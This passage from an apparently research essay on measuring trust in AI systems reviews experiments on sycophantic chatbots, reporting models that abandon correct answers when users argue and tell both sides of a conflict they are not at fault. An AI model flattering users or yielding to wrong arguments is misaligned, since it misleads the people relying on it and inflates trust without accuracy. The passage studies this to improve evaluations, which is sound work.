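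These differences may partly reflect dislike of the chatbot that didn't flatter, which was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. There was no neutral version. The integrity score is also an uncertain guide to honesty. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same research, lists "is considerate" and "has goodwill" among the score's six items. A chatbot that takes the user's side may seem considerate even to someone who doubts its honesty.

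One of the experiments also provides further evidence that people can trust an adviser less without being less influenced by its flattery. Cheng and colleagues told some people that the advice came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposedly human adviser more, by 0.56 points for competence and 1.09 for integrity. But the supposed source had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

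The way a chatbot expresses agreement may also affect trust. In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that agreement from a neutral-sounding model seemed authentic and increased trust. Compliments could also increase trust by making the model seem more socially present. A developer might therefore raise a model's trust score by changing its tone, without changing the quality of its answers.

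*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of the same language model. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and a baseline version had no special instructions. The researchers asked each version factual questions and then repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

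In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become the standard. They gave the objective version an average trust rating of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. They did not trust the two sycophantic versions significantly more or less than the baseline, although those versions were much worse at defending correct answers.

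These ratings do not show that people preferred wrong answers, because the policy questions had no agreed answers and participants never saw how the versions did on factual questions. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, participants were judging a different contract from factual accuracy. The objective version may also have sounded less friendly, since the instructions did not vary tone and agreement separately. Still, a company choosing among the four versions by these trust ratings would have had no reason to pick the most accurate one.

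In a second experiment, 198 people improved their own emails with the chatbot's feedback. Another language model graded the final emails, and their quality did not differ detectably between the four versions of the chatbot, so the preferred versions did not appear to give better help here either. The emails were fairly easy to write, so the quality of the feedback may not have mattered much.

### What carries over from classifiers

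Several findings about classifiers apply to chatbots with little change. People who can't recognise a chatbot's errors judge it by other things, including whether it agrees with them. A trust rating still has no unit, and users see only the answers to their own questions.

Averaging across users is less of a safeguard with a chatbot. A classifier normally gives the same letter the same label for every user. If Ruth thinks the letter is private and Omar thinks it is business, its label must contradict one of them, whereas a chatbot can tell both that they are right. Naveed and Fain tested this with 1,591 personal conflicts, each described once from each side. The strongly sycophantic version told both sides that they were not at fault in 63% of the conflicts, compared with 25% for the baseline and 19% for the objective version. Such a chatbot could earn high trust from everyone, including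 people who contradict one another.

Training also affects classifiers and language models differently. A person who teaches a classifier can pass on her own mistakes, but the classifier can only choose from a fixed set of labels, so it can't reword a wrong label to make it more convincing. A language model produces arguments along with its answers, and training on approval can change those arguments.

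Even a good accuracy test may not show how accurate a model is when someone argues with it. Naveed and Fain compared four versions of a model, which all scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test that did not mention the user's opinion. When someone argued for a wrong answer, their scores ranged from 9% to 82%.

### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation that compares trust with performance should report six things, each of which prevents a particular mistake.

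- Accuracy on a fixed set of held-out examples prevents a comparison from depending on which examples a query policy or a user happened to choose. For a chatbot, the set should include questions on which the user argues for a wrong answer.
- People's own estimates of accuracy, as a percentage, make it unnecessary to guess what a trust rating of 4 out of 7 means. The question should specify which outputs people are estimating, since the ones they saw may be harder than the ones they will meet later.
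- The shares of right and wrong outputs that people accept, reported separately, distinguish careful users like Lena from users like Omar with the same acceptance rate. The number of wrong outputs matters too. If a person accepts 40% of 20 wrong labels, the standard error is about 11 percentage points.
- Scores on a validated trust scale, with its reliability among these participants, help readers judge whether a weak correlation could be due to noise. Separate results for the items on deception prevent readers from mistaking general wariness for a feeling of having been deceived.
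- Correlations across individuals prevent readers from assuming that the people who trust a system more are the ones who accept more of its outputs. An experiment needs about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. Smaller studies should still publish theirs so that reviewers can combine them, because Patton had to leave out many papers that lacked such figures.
- A condition in which performance changes, alongside a group for whom it stays the same, helps to separate trust in the system's ability from trust in its interface or manner. The change must be one that participants can see. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, people recognise the extra errors and their average trust stays at 5.2, then the original 5.2 was not evidence that the system was accurate.
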